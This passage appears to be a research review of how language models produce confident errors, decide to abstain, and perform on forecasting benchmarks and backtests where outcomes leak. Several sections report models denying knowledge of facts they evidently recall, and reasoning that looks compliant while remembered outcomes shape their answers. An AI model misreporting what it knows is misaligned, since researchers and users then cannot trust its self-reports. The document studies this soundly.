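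Llama's associated errors resembled its correct answers at all three steps. Its activations at the name were about as strong, its attention heads carried about as much information forward, and by a late layer the activations at the final position had become specific to the person in both cases. The model also concentrated its probability on a few answers, as it does when it is right. Nothing in this process has to differ depending on whether the answer is true, so a probe that detects whether the model has recalled something about Obama will respond to Chicago, the wrong birthplace, as it does to Honolulu, the right one.

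Such an association can mislead people too. Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct answer, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Part of this result is circular, as the researchers acknowledge. They sorted the errors by attention to the name, so attention would be expected to look similar for associated errors and correct answers. Their better evidence comes from disturbing the activations at the name and at the final position, which they didn't use to sort the errors. Each disturbance affected associated errors and correct answers similarly, and unassociated errors much less.

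The good results on unassociated errors are also somewhat less impressive than they look. Using page views alone, with no access to the model, gives a score of 0.87, so much of a probe's 0.93 may come from detecting that the person is obscure.

This matters most for well-known people. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. At one setting, a detector caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers about popular people, it would flag about 84 of the 140 associated errors and 167 of the 520 correct answers. A user who discarded every flagged answer would lose about two correct answers for each associated error caught.

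Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So when the model had recalled something about the person, it refused about as often whether its answer was true or false. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%.

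Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. That seems right for the models they tested, although the best probe's score of 0.69 is clearly above chance. It may be less true of models trained differently. Kazei measured how much better a probe predicts correctness than the question text alone does. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the probe's advantage was 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B.

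Kazei suggests that training after pretraining explains the difference. Llama's developers trained the model on generated refusals to questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Cheang and colleagues used a version of Llama without this training. However, Kazei did not separate associated from unassociated errors, so the stronger signal in the newer Llama might come mostly from the kind that is easier to detect.

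The two kinds of error also don't match the distinction between recall and prediction. "Obama was born in Chicago" is clearly a recall error, because the training data surely contained the right city. "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" looks more like a guess from general patterns, and it is a prediction error if her birthplace was never in the training data. The internal evidence therefore separates answers that draw on stored facts about the subject from answers that don't. Forecasts could belong to either group, since training data contains a great deal about some candidates and nothing about others.

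### The decision to answer

A model that cannot supply a fact can still abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this decision comes about in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They read it off just before the model produces its first token, when every possible token has a score. Seventeen tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", tend to begin an admission of ignorance, and the researchers treated all others as the start of an answer. The margin is

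Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention)

If the margin is positive, the model tends to answer. For example, if the question is where Obama was born, and "Honolulu" scores 18 while "Unfortunately" scores 11, the margin is 7 and the model will almost certainly name a city. Each extra point makes the answering token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the abstaining one. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so it was about 26 times as likely to begin with the top-scoring answering token as with the top-scoring abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

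The researchers used three datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. KUQ has questions with no definitive answer, including ones about unsolved problems and future events. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue has questions that are missing one of the documents needed to work out the answer. All three also have answerable questions for comparison.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of them, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Because the models' scores already distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, Nguyen and colleagues describe these answers as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

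To find the components responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising attention heads and MLPs. A gate at 1 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a gate at 0 removes it. They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. Gates on components that don't affect the decision move with the pressure, while gates on components that matter resist it.

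The resistant components made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model (median 5.2%). In all ten models, components that favour answering outnumbered those that favour abstention over the first 80% of the layers. The researchers infer that a tendency to answer builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it. Making the abstention components three times as strong cut the share of unanswerable questions with a positive margin from 29.6% to 19.7%. Making them a thousand times as strong still did not bring the share to zero. Making the answering components ten times as strong almost eliminated wrongful abstention.

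Some results don't fit the simple picture in which early components favour answering and late ones favour abstention. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that supposedly favour answering, the model switched from abstaining to answering on 32% of all test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3%. This is partly because of how the method labels components. A component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled as favouring abstention, although it pushes the model towards an answer in both cases. The method is better at finding components that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions than at showing whether each one favours answering or abstaining.

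The 27% also depends on what counts as unanswerable. One KUQ question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes. This counts as a failure to abstain in the study because the dataset lists the question as an open research problem, but a cautious doctor might well have given the same answer.

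KUQ includes questions about future events, which could have helped to show whether the same mechanism makes models abstain when they can't predict an event and when they can't recall a fact. But Nguyen and colleagues report results by dataset, not by type of question, and the KUQ figure combines future events with unsolved problems and other questions. Averaged over the ten models, the margin was positive for 33% of KUQ's unanswerable questions, 39% of SQuAD 2.0's and 10% of MuSiQue's. The researchers also pooled the datasets when they chose which components to test and identified one circuit per model, so finding a single circuit isn't evidence that different types of question share it.

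A breakdown of KUQ would answer only half of the question, because none of the three datasets tests facts that a model has read and forgotten, and the researchers exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. A direct test would be to find the circuit once with obscure old facts and once with events after the knowledge cutoff, then count the components that appear in both. Removing the components found with one set and measuring abstention on the other would show whether the overlap matters.

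### Old facts and new events

Kazei's experiments come closer to this comparison. The benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the models' cutoff, 153 are about obscure facts from before it, and 488 are about later events. The obscure facts were probably in the training data, so wrong answers about them are recall errors, while wrong answers about the later events are prediction errors.

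Qwen3-1.7B gave wrong answers to 156 questions about the period before its knowledge cutoff and refused none. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger. It also failed to correctly answer 393 questions about later events, but it refused to answer 147 of these, usually beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

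This model therefore seems to abstain in response to the date of the event rather than a gap in its memory. Nearly all the questions about later events name a year, and Kazei wrote many of them to provoke refusals. But a recent year isn't enough by itself, since the model still invented answers to 246 of these questions. Among the questions about later events, a probe predicted which ones the model would refuse 9.6 percentage points better than the question's text did. Asking the same questions without the year, or adding a recent year to questions about old facts, would show how much the date contributes.

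Models differ in when they refuse. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, and Gemma 2 2B came between Llama and Qwen. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found features associated with refusal but none that marked an invented answer. Kazei concludes that this model tries to answer by default and needs a special trigger to refuse, the reverse of Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

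The default therefore depends on the model, and probably on its later training. Different refusal rates for old facts and new events are weak evidence that the errors have different mechanisms, because developers can teach a model a stock reply about its knowledge cutoff without changing how it remembers or predicts anything.

### Detecting an invention without preventing it

A language model can make up facts about things that don't exist, even though there is no true answer for it to confuse with a false one. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real things to Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC of 1). The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented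 things.

The researchers tried to reduce invented answers by pushing the model's activations in the direction that marks a name as invented. When they calculated this direction from the difference between the two groups' activations, the model refused less often and invented more. A second direction, based on words that begin cautious or confident replies, reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%.

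They also calculated a direction that promotes words typical of a refusal. The angle between this direction and the second detection direction was 83 degrees, close to the 90 degrees that would mean they were unrelated. The activations can therefore contain a clear signal that Norlandia is unfamiliar while hardly affecting the words that would express it.

Galeone and colleagues took a feature that responds to unfamiliar names and strengthened it by up to 50 times, but refusals didn't change. This seems to conflict with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who succeeded in causing refusals in the same model. A likely reason, which neither team tested, is that Galeone and colleagues' feature was in layer 22, after the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that fetch attributes had already acted. Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in much earlier layers.

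Galeone and colleagues then turned the second detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of 115 questions, using the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of the 55 questions about real things. But they compared the rotated direction only with no intervention. In an earlier trial on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18, so the rotation may have contributed little.

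The angle doesn't predict behaviour either. In Llama 3.2 1B, the two directions were also nearly perpendicular, at 78 degrees, but the model refused every question about an invented entity. It must distinguish real names from invented ones through some other internal mechanism. Galeone and colleagues therefore warn against using the angle to judge how easily somebody could steer a model.

Nguyen and colleagues found a more practical way to use the internal signal. Without changing the model, they trained a small separate network to decide from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. The network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and it wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% for the margin. It also beat the margin on two datasets it had not trained on. The components evidently carry information that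 the model loses when it adds their contributions together. However, this method addresses unanswerable questions, and nothing in the study suggests that it would catch a false claim such as "Obama was born in Chicago".

Even when an intervention makes a model begin a refusal, the model may still go on to answer. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At a moderate strength, 97% of its replies began with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% were refusals. The rest began with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then stated an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Gemma 2 2B refused in 30 to 40% of cases at moderate strengths and in 87% at a much higher one.

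Pushing in the opposite direction turned most of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers and hardly any into right ones, so Qwen had not been refusing questions it could answer. Almost all of its correct answers stayed correct under the same push. The intervention mainly controlled the first few words of the reply, and whether a true answer followed depended on whether the model could recall the fact.

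This also complicates Nguyen and colleagues' results, because they measured the effect of strengthening a component by the margin, which concerns only the first token. The margin predicts a model's behavior well when there is no intervention, but after one, some apparent abstentions may be invented answers that open cautiously.

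## Forecasting tests: live questions and backtests

A test of prediction has to rule out memory in advance, because a model's answer would look the same whether it remembered the outcome or worked it out. For example, a model whose training data run into 2025 might give Donald Trump a 97% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. Its Brier score on that question would be nearly perfect, at (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009, but it would probably have read the result.

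The surest way to prevent a model from remembering the outcome is to ask about outcomes that nobody knows yet. Asking about events after a model's published training cutoff is less reliable, because some models know of later events or can look them up. In a live test, the tester collects the forecasts first and then waits for the events. Models can't remember the outcomes, but they still draw on other remembered facts. An experiment on the live benchmark Prophet Arena examined this use of remembered facts directly.

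### A live test from question to score

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of live tournaments called FutureEval, in which developers enter automated forecasters, or bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about events between January and May. One question was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March.

Metaculus gives all its own bots the same prompt, which contains the question, some background, the exact rules for deciding the answer, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to each answer. The prompt also advises it to put extra weight on the status quo. Outside developers can design their bots however they like. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of news and web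 search at once and combined repeated forecasts.

Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Once the outcomes were known, it combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, did the same for the Pros, and compared the two. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

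100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

Suppose the bots give OpenAI a 40% chance of filing in time and the Pros give it 50%. If the company doesn't file, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or 18 points. If it does, they lose 22.

### Bots against people in 2026

The gap between the two teams has almost closed. In the summer 2026 tournament, the Pros led by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

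| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. It is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In the spring, 99 questions could only place the true gap between −4.87 and 2.37.

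The result applies to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot that season, compared with nine in the spring.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. In the summer of 2025, a Metaculus bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) gives these standings and withdraws De Neufville's earlier judgement that AI forecasters were not close to human performance. (De Neufville has worked with Preseen, a company that makes such forecasters.) In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI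 to predict the future* (October 2026).

ForecastBench, another live test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, were 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model.

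The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that uses only database questions, 17 submissions were ahead of them.

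This comparison is weaker than the one with the Pros, because the two sides didn't answer the same questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with current systems. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that AI developers now know what kinds of database question to expect, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time and under severe time pressure. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable.

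A system may also rank high on the market questions with little foresight. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore outrank 84% of them. Paleka and colleagues had warned about such copying and proposed that benchmarks measure how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

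Most of the leading systems are specialized, with their own methods for searching and for combining forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

### What a rank says about calibration

A forecaster can top a ranking through overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster would allow for both results, while a gambler would treat one candidate's victory as certain and answer everything else accordingly. The gambler does terribly about half the time, but in a contest with many forecasters, a gambler who guessed right may well come first. Good results over several tournaments are therefore better evidence of skill than a single win.

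Neither the institute's July announcement nor Metaculus's spring analysis reports calibration separately from accuracy. But the head-to-head scores give some indirect evidence. Suppose the true chance is 80% on every question, and the Pros say 80% while the bots say 95%. The bots' average score would be

100 × (0.8 × ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.2 × ln(0.05/0.20)) = −14

The actual gap in the summer was 0.26 points. The bot team was therefore probably not much more overconfident than the Pros, unless better information made up for the points it lost that way.

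The underlying models may still be poorly calibrated. Combining ten bots can hide overconfidence in the individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, compared with −1.25 for the team. A user who asks a chatbot for a forecast usually gets one answer from one model, so the team's results may make the chatbot look more trustworthy than it is.

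### How outcomes leak into backtests

Live tests are slow. ForecastBench ranks a new system only after 50 days, and a forecast for 2030 will take years to check. Many researchers therefore use backtests, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened as if they had not.

In a backtest, memory can easily be mistaken for forecasting skill. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with an even chance of yes or no. A model that can't predict the outcomes and assigns 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. If it remembers half of the outcomes and answers those questions with certainty, its score falls to 0.125, which looks like a large improvement in forecasting.

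A backtest can leak outcomes even if the model has never read them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A tester in 2025 who uses only questions with settled answers can include this one only if the answer is no, so a model that knows the date of the test can deduce the answer. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

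Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away the answer. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Such datasets include altered versions of their questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers could still correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset with the Detroit question.

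Searches can also leak outcomes, even when they are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only pages from before the announcement. The results included a page dated January that mentioned the prize. A subtler leak can occur even when every page really is old. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. The search engine's ranking of old pages seems to have been influenced by later events.

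The model may also have read other people's forecasts. A question on the site Manifold about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 had attracted bets and explanations since May 2023. A model trained on that page could match the human forecasters by copying them.

A tester can avoid some of these leaks by including only questions that could have been settled by the test date whatever the answer, and by searching a fixed archive with an old search method. Neither measure removes what the model remembers, and researchers have mostly relied on instructions to address that problem.

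### Pretended and real ignorance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether an instruction to ignore later knowledge works. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 when answering yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. In one set, 201 questions had settled before the earliest model's cutoff in April 2024, so the answers could have been in any of the models' training data. In the other, 276 questions settled after the latest cutoff in January 2025, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

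Without the instruction, the models averaged a Brier score of about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, which is barely better than saying 50% every time. (Li and colleagues in one place label the 0.11 as a score with the instruction, but that doesn't fit their other results.) The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the older and newer questions. The newer questions weren't much harder for people, whose early forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one.

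The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to set aside events that got heavy news coverage. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Its reasoning cited parliamentary votes that it could not have known about under the instruction.

Reasoning models were worse than the others at forecasting as if an outcome were unknown, although they forecast well when it really was unknown to them. With the instruction, the average gap between older and newer questions was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the six others. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written arguments contained no detectable reference to later events. Their reasoning usually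 appeared to follow the instruction even when knowledge of the outcome improved the forecasts, so a tester can't certify a backtest by reading the reasoning.

Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning teaches models to construct acceptable arguments for answers they already have. The WikiProfile study suggests a simpler explanation, that reasoning may help models recall stored facts, including facts they should ignore. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and three models are too few for a firm conclusion about reasoning models in general.

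The comparison between the two sets of questions also has a problem. A model that really reasoned from January 2023 would have to forecast at most 16 months ahead for the older questions but at least two years ahead for the newer ones, so it could do worse on the newer ones even without any leak. The human forecasts don't settle this, because people made them soon after each question opened.

Li and colleagues have better evidence from questions that settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, though GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither could have read about. The most likely cause is that DeepSeek remembered outcomes. But it had also read more recent news, which can improve a forecast even without containing the answer. FutureSearch, a forecasting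 company, says that in its own backtests it can't rule out the same advantage for Claude Opus 5.

### Right answers that a model says it doesn't know

Another safeguard is to ask the model whether it already knows the answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 facts about the American economy between 1999 and 2026, including inflation figures, month-end share prices, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

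For a number such as a share price, the researchers first have the model choose from four values and record whether it is right. A second prompt lists each value twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it doesn't know and is guessing. In a third prompt, the researchers ask for a prediction, and in a fourth they ask for the same prediction but tell the model to assume that it is the end of the previous month.

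GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct value, $55.51, as its guess. When told that the date was 31 December 2020, it again denied knowing the price and "predicted" $55.51, which a backtest would count as a successful forecast.

With four options, one such answer could easily be luck, so the totals matter more. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues kept only the 1,340 facts that were hard to get right with a simple rule. They left out numbers a model could get right by choosing the option nearest the previous month's value, and weighted the Federal Reserve's decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would score no better than chance. Guessing would then be right about 27% of the time.

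| Model | Correct | Says it knows | Correct when it says it knows | Correct when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The second column covers all 2,226 facts, so it isn't exactly comparable with the first. But GPT-5's answers clearly reflected more knowledge than it claimed, especially about share prices, for which it was right 59% of the time but claimed knowledge only 5% of the time. The two Qwen models claimed knowledge of about 70% of the facts but did little better than chance. Llama's accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but the model still claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023.

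A researcher might try to clean up a backtest by keeping only the facts that the model says it doesn't know. For GPT-5, this would keep 46% of the facts from the period its knowledge covers, but the model would still get 75% of them right, compared with 33% for the period after its knowledge ends. The filter therefore leaves most of the leak in place. It works better for GPT-4o (37% right before the cutoff, 32% after) and Llama (31% before, 27% after), but it would discard 78% of Llama's facts.

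Giving the model a date in the past changed what it said about its knowledge and almost nothing else. The share of facts that GPT-5 claimed to know already fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. In a simulated backtest with such dates, three of the four larger models presented nearly all their answers as predictions:

| Model | Answers presented as predictions | Correct among these | Correct after the model's knowledge ends |
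|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 51% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% | 38% | 32% |

GPT-5's 39% is a better guide to how well it predicts such figures than its 82% on the backtest. The 39% is above chance, perhaps because some series follow trends.

The developers' stated cutoffs were safer to rely on than the models' own statements. None of the three models with a stated cutoff showed measurable knowledge of these facts after it, and Llama's knowledge ended ten quarters before its cutoff. This is reassuring for tests of this kind, but the models may still know about a few widely reported events after their cutoffs.

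### Is the denial dishonest?

GPT-5's reply about Intel gives the correct price but denies knowing it. The denial is a lie only if GPT-5 believes that it does know the price, and the result doesn't show this. Nothing in the plain question rewards a denial, and the prompt tells the model to admit it if it doesn't know.

GPT-5 may even be right to say that it doesn't know. WikiProfile tested recognition separately from recall, and GPT-5 may recognize 55.51 among four prices but be unable to recall it unprompted. It also seems to say "I know" only when it is nearly sure, since it is right 95% of the time when it says so. A person who was 60% sure of a share price would probably say "I don't know, but my guess is 55.51", and nobody would call that a lie. If so, the test is at fault for allowing only "know" and "don't know".

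But this kind of caution doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5 was right about 75% of the facts it said it didn't know from the period it has knowledge of. Many of those answers must have come from memory, and calling them all guesses misleads the user about how reliable they are. This looks like a failure of self-knowledge, in which the model has stored a fact but can't tell that it has. DeepSeek is a clearer example, because it claims to know the facts it gets wrong almost as often as the ones it gets right.

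The denials in the dated prompt are different because GPT-5 is following an instruction to play somebody who doesn't know the outcome. It often claims to know the outcome when the prompt contains no date, and almost never does when told to answer as it would have in the past. MASK's rule would count the change as a lie, but it is closer to acting, like the answers of a model told to play a flat-earther. The imitation is also unconvincing, since a forecaster in December 2020 could not have been so accurate. The denial still misleads a researcher who reads it as evidence of ignorance.

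Qian and colleagues asked each question only once, so their results don't show whether the denials are stable. Researchers could follow up by asking GPT-5 for the Intel price several times without options, then showing it the four values and asking for the probability of each. If GPT-5 can't produce the price and gives 55.51 a 60% chance, its denial was reasonable. If it gives the price every time and still denies knowing it, it either lacks self-knowledge or is misreporting what it believes. Rewarding it for admitting knowledge would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that is aware of its knowledge could easily change its answer.

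### Making a model recall its cutoff

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, propose a better way to make a model act as if it knew nothing after a given date. Before answering, the model writes one short sentence restating its pretended cutoff, then another recalling relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. This is meant to direct the model towards knowledge it may use without a long chain of reasoning that might bring up later events.

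They tested this on three models. Some of the questions were counterfactual, requiring the model to work out what it would have expected if it hadn't known about some later event. On these questions, the two sentences together raised the success rate from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered its rate to 25%. On simpler factual questions, the two sentences together helped Llama and GPT-4o but made gpt-oss-120b slightly worse.

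Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether 900 wars, battles and other events had ever happened, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The average success rate rose from 72% to 90%. The right answer was always no, so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. The test measures how consistently a model denies later events, but not whether it can still use what it knows from before the cutoff.

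The method helps models follow the instruction better, but that is not enough for a backtest, because a model can deny that an event has happened while its memory of the event still influences the probability it gives. Qian and colleagues found almost exactly this when specifying a date stopped GPT-5 from claiming knowledge but left its accuracy unchanged. To show that the new prompts prevent leaks, researchers would have to test them on the same financial facts. If the prompts work, GPT-5's accuracy on the period it remembers should fall from 82% to near the 39% it achieves on later months. That seems unlikely, since even the best success rate on the counterfactual questions leaves about three failures in ten.

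## What happens inside a model that makes a forecast

When a user asks a model who Ukraine's next prime minister will be, the model has no stored answer. It may remember the likely candidates or find their names in news articles in its prompt, but it still has to choose between them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) examines the activations behind such forecasts. The researchers come from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Eternis, which trains forecasting models.

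Their questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles, and another discarded the bad ones and removed hints of the answer, leaving about 52,000 for training. One test question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). The prompt usually includes extracts from five news articles, all published at least a month before the question's deadline.

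The forecaster gives a short answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

2pq − q²

The average score is highest, at p², when q equals p, so a forecaster does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its true probability. Kalai and colleagues warned about the trick of giving an answer that has no chance of being right and stating 0% confidence in it. That trick scores 0, while an honest 40% forecast scores 0.16 on average.

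The main model in the study is Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B), which Eternis made by training Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and the test questions are about events from May to August 2025, so EF-8B's training data could not have included the outcomes.

### Training a probe on outcomes

The researchers had EF-8B answer each training question once, with its usual written reasoning. Another language model compared the answer with the real outcome and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a probe to estimate, from the activations in one layer of EF-8B, the probability that the answer was right. Training the probe did not change EF-8B.

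Training minimizes a penalty of −ln p when the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong, where p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. For a wrong answer, the penalty is 2.30 if the estimate was 90% and 0.92 if it was 60%. If 60% of a large group of similar forecasts come true, an estimate of 60% for all of them gives the lowest total penalty, so this training favours calibration.

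A forecast with its reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, so the probe has to combine their activations. Sarfati and colleagues tried a plain average, a weighted average, and a method that records which activations tend to rise and fall together. They tested all three at each of the model's 36 layers and at seven points from the start of the reasoning to the end. The best results came from the third method at layer 21, late in the reasoning.

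They seem to have chosen the probe using results on the 302 test questions, which would make it look slightly better than it is. They repeated the experiment on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general models without the forecasting training, and chose the probes for these models using separate questions.

### Equal ranking, unequal calibration

EF-8B's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but much too high above 50%. When it stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates matched the results much more closely.

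| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For EF-8B, the probe halves the calibration error but is no better at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 50 forecasts at 93%, of which 70% come true, and 50 at 75%, of which 44% come true. Its ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.23 and 0.31, which is 0.27. Replacing every 93% with 70% and every 75% with 44% reduces the ECE to zero but doesn't change the AUROC, because the forecasts stay in the same order.

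EF-8B's own numbers therefore separate its better forecasts from its worse ones as well as the probe does, although the two may rank some forecasts differently. Its main fault is using the wrong scale. A user with a record of its past forecasts could correct much of this error with a conversion table, without access to the activations.

Sarfati and colleagues compare the probe with such a table for mathematics, but not for forecasts. On competition problems, a Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 after conversion, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe ranked the answers better.

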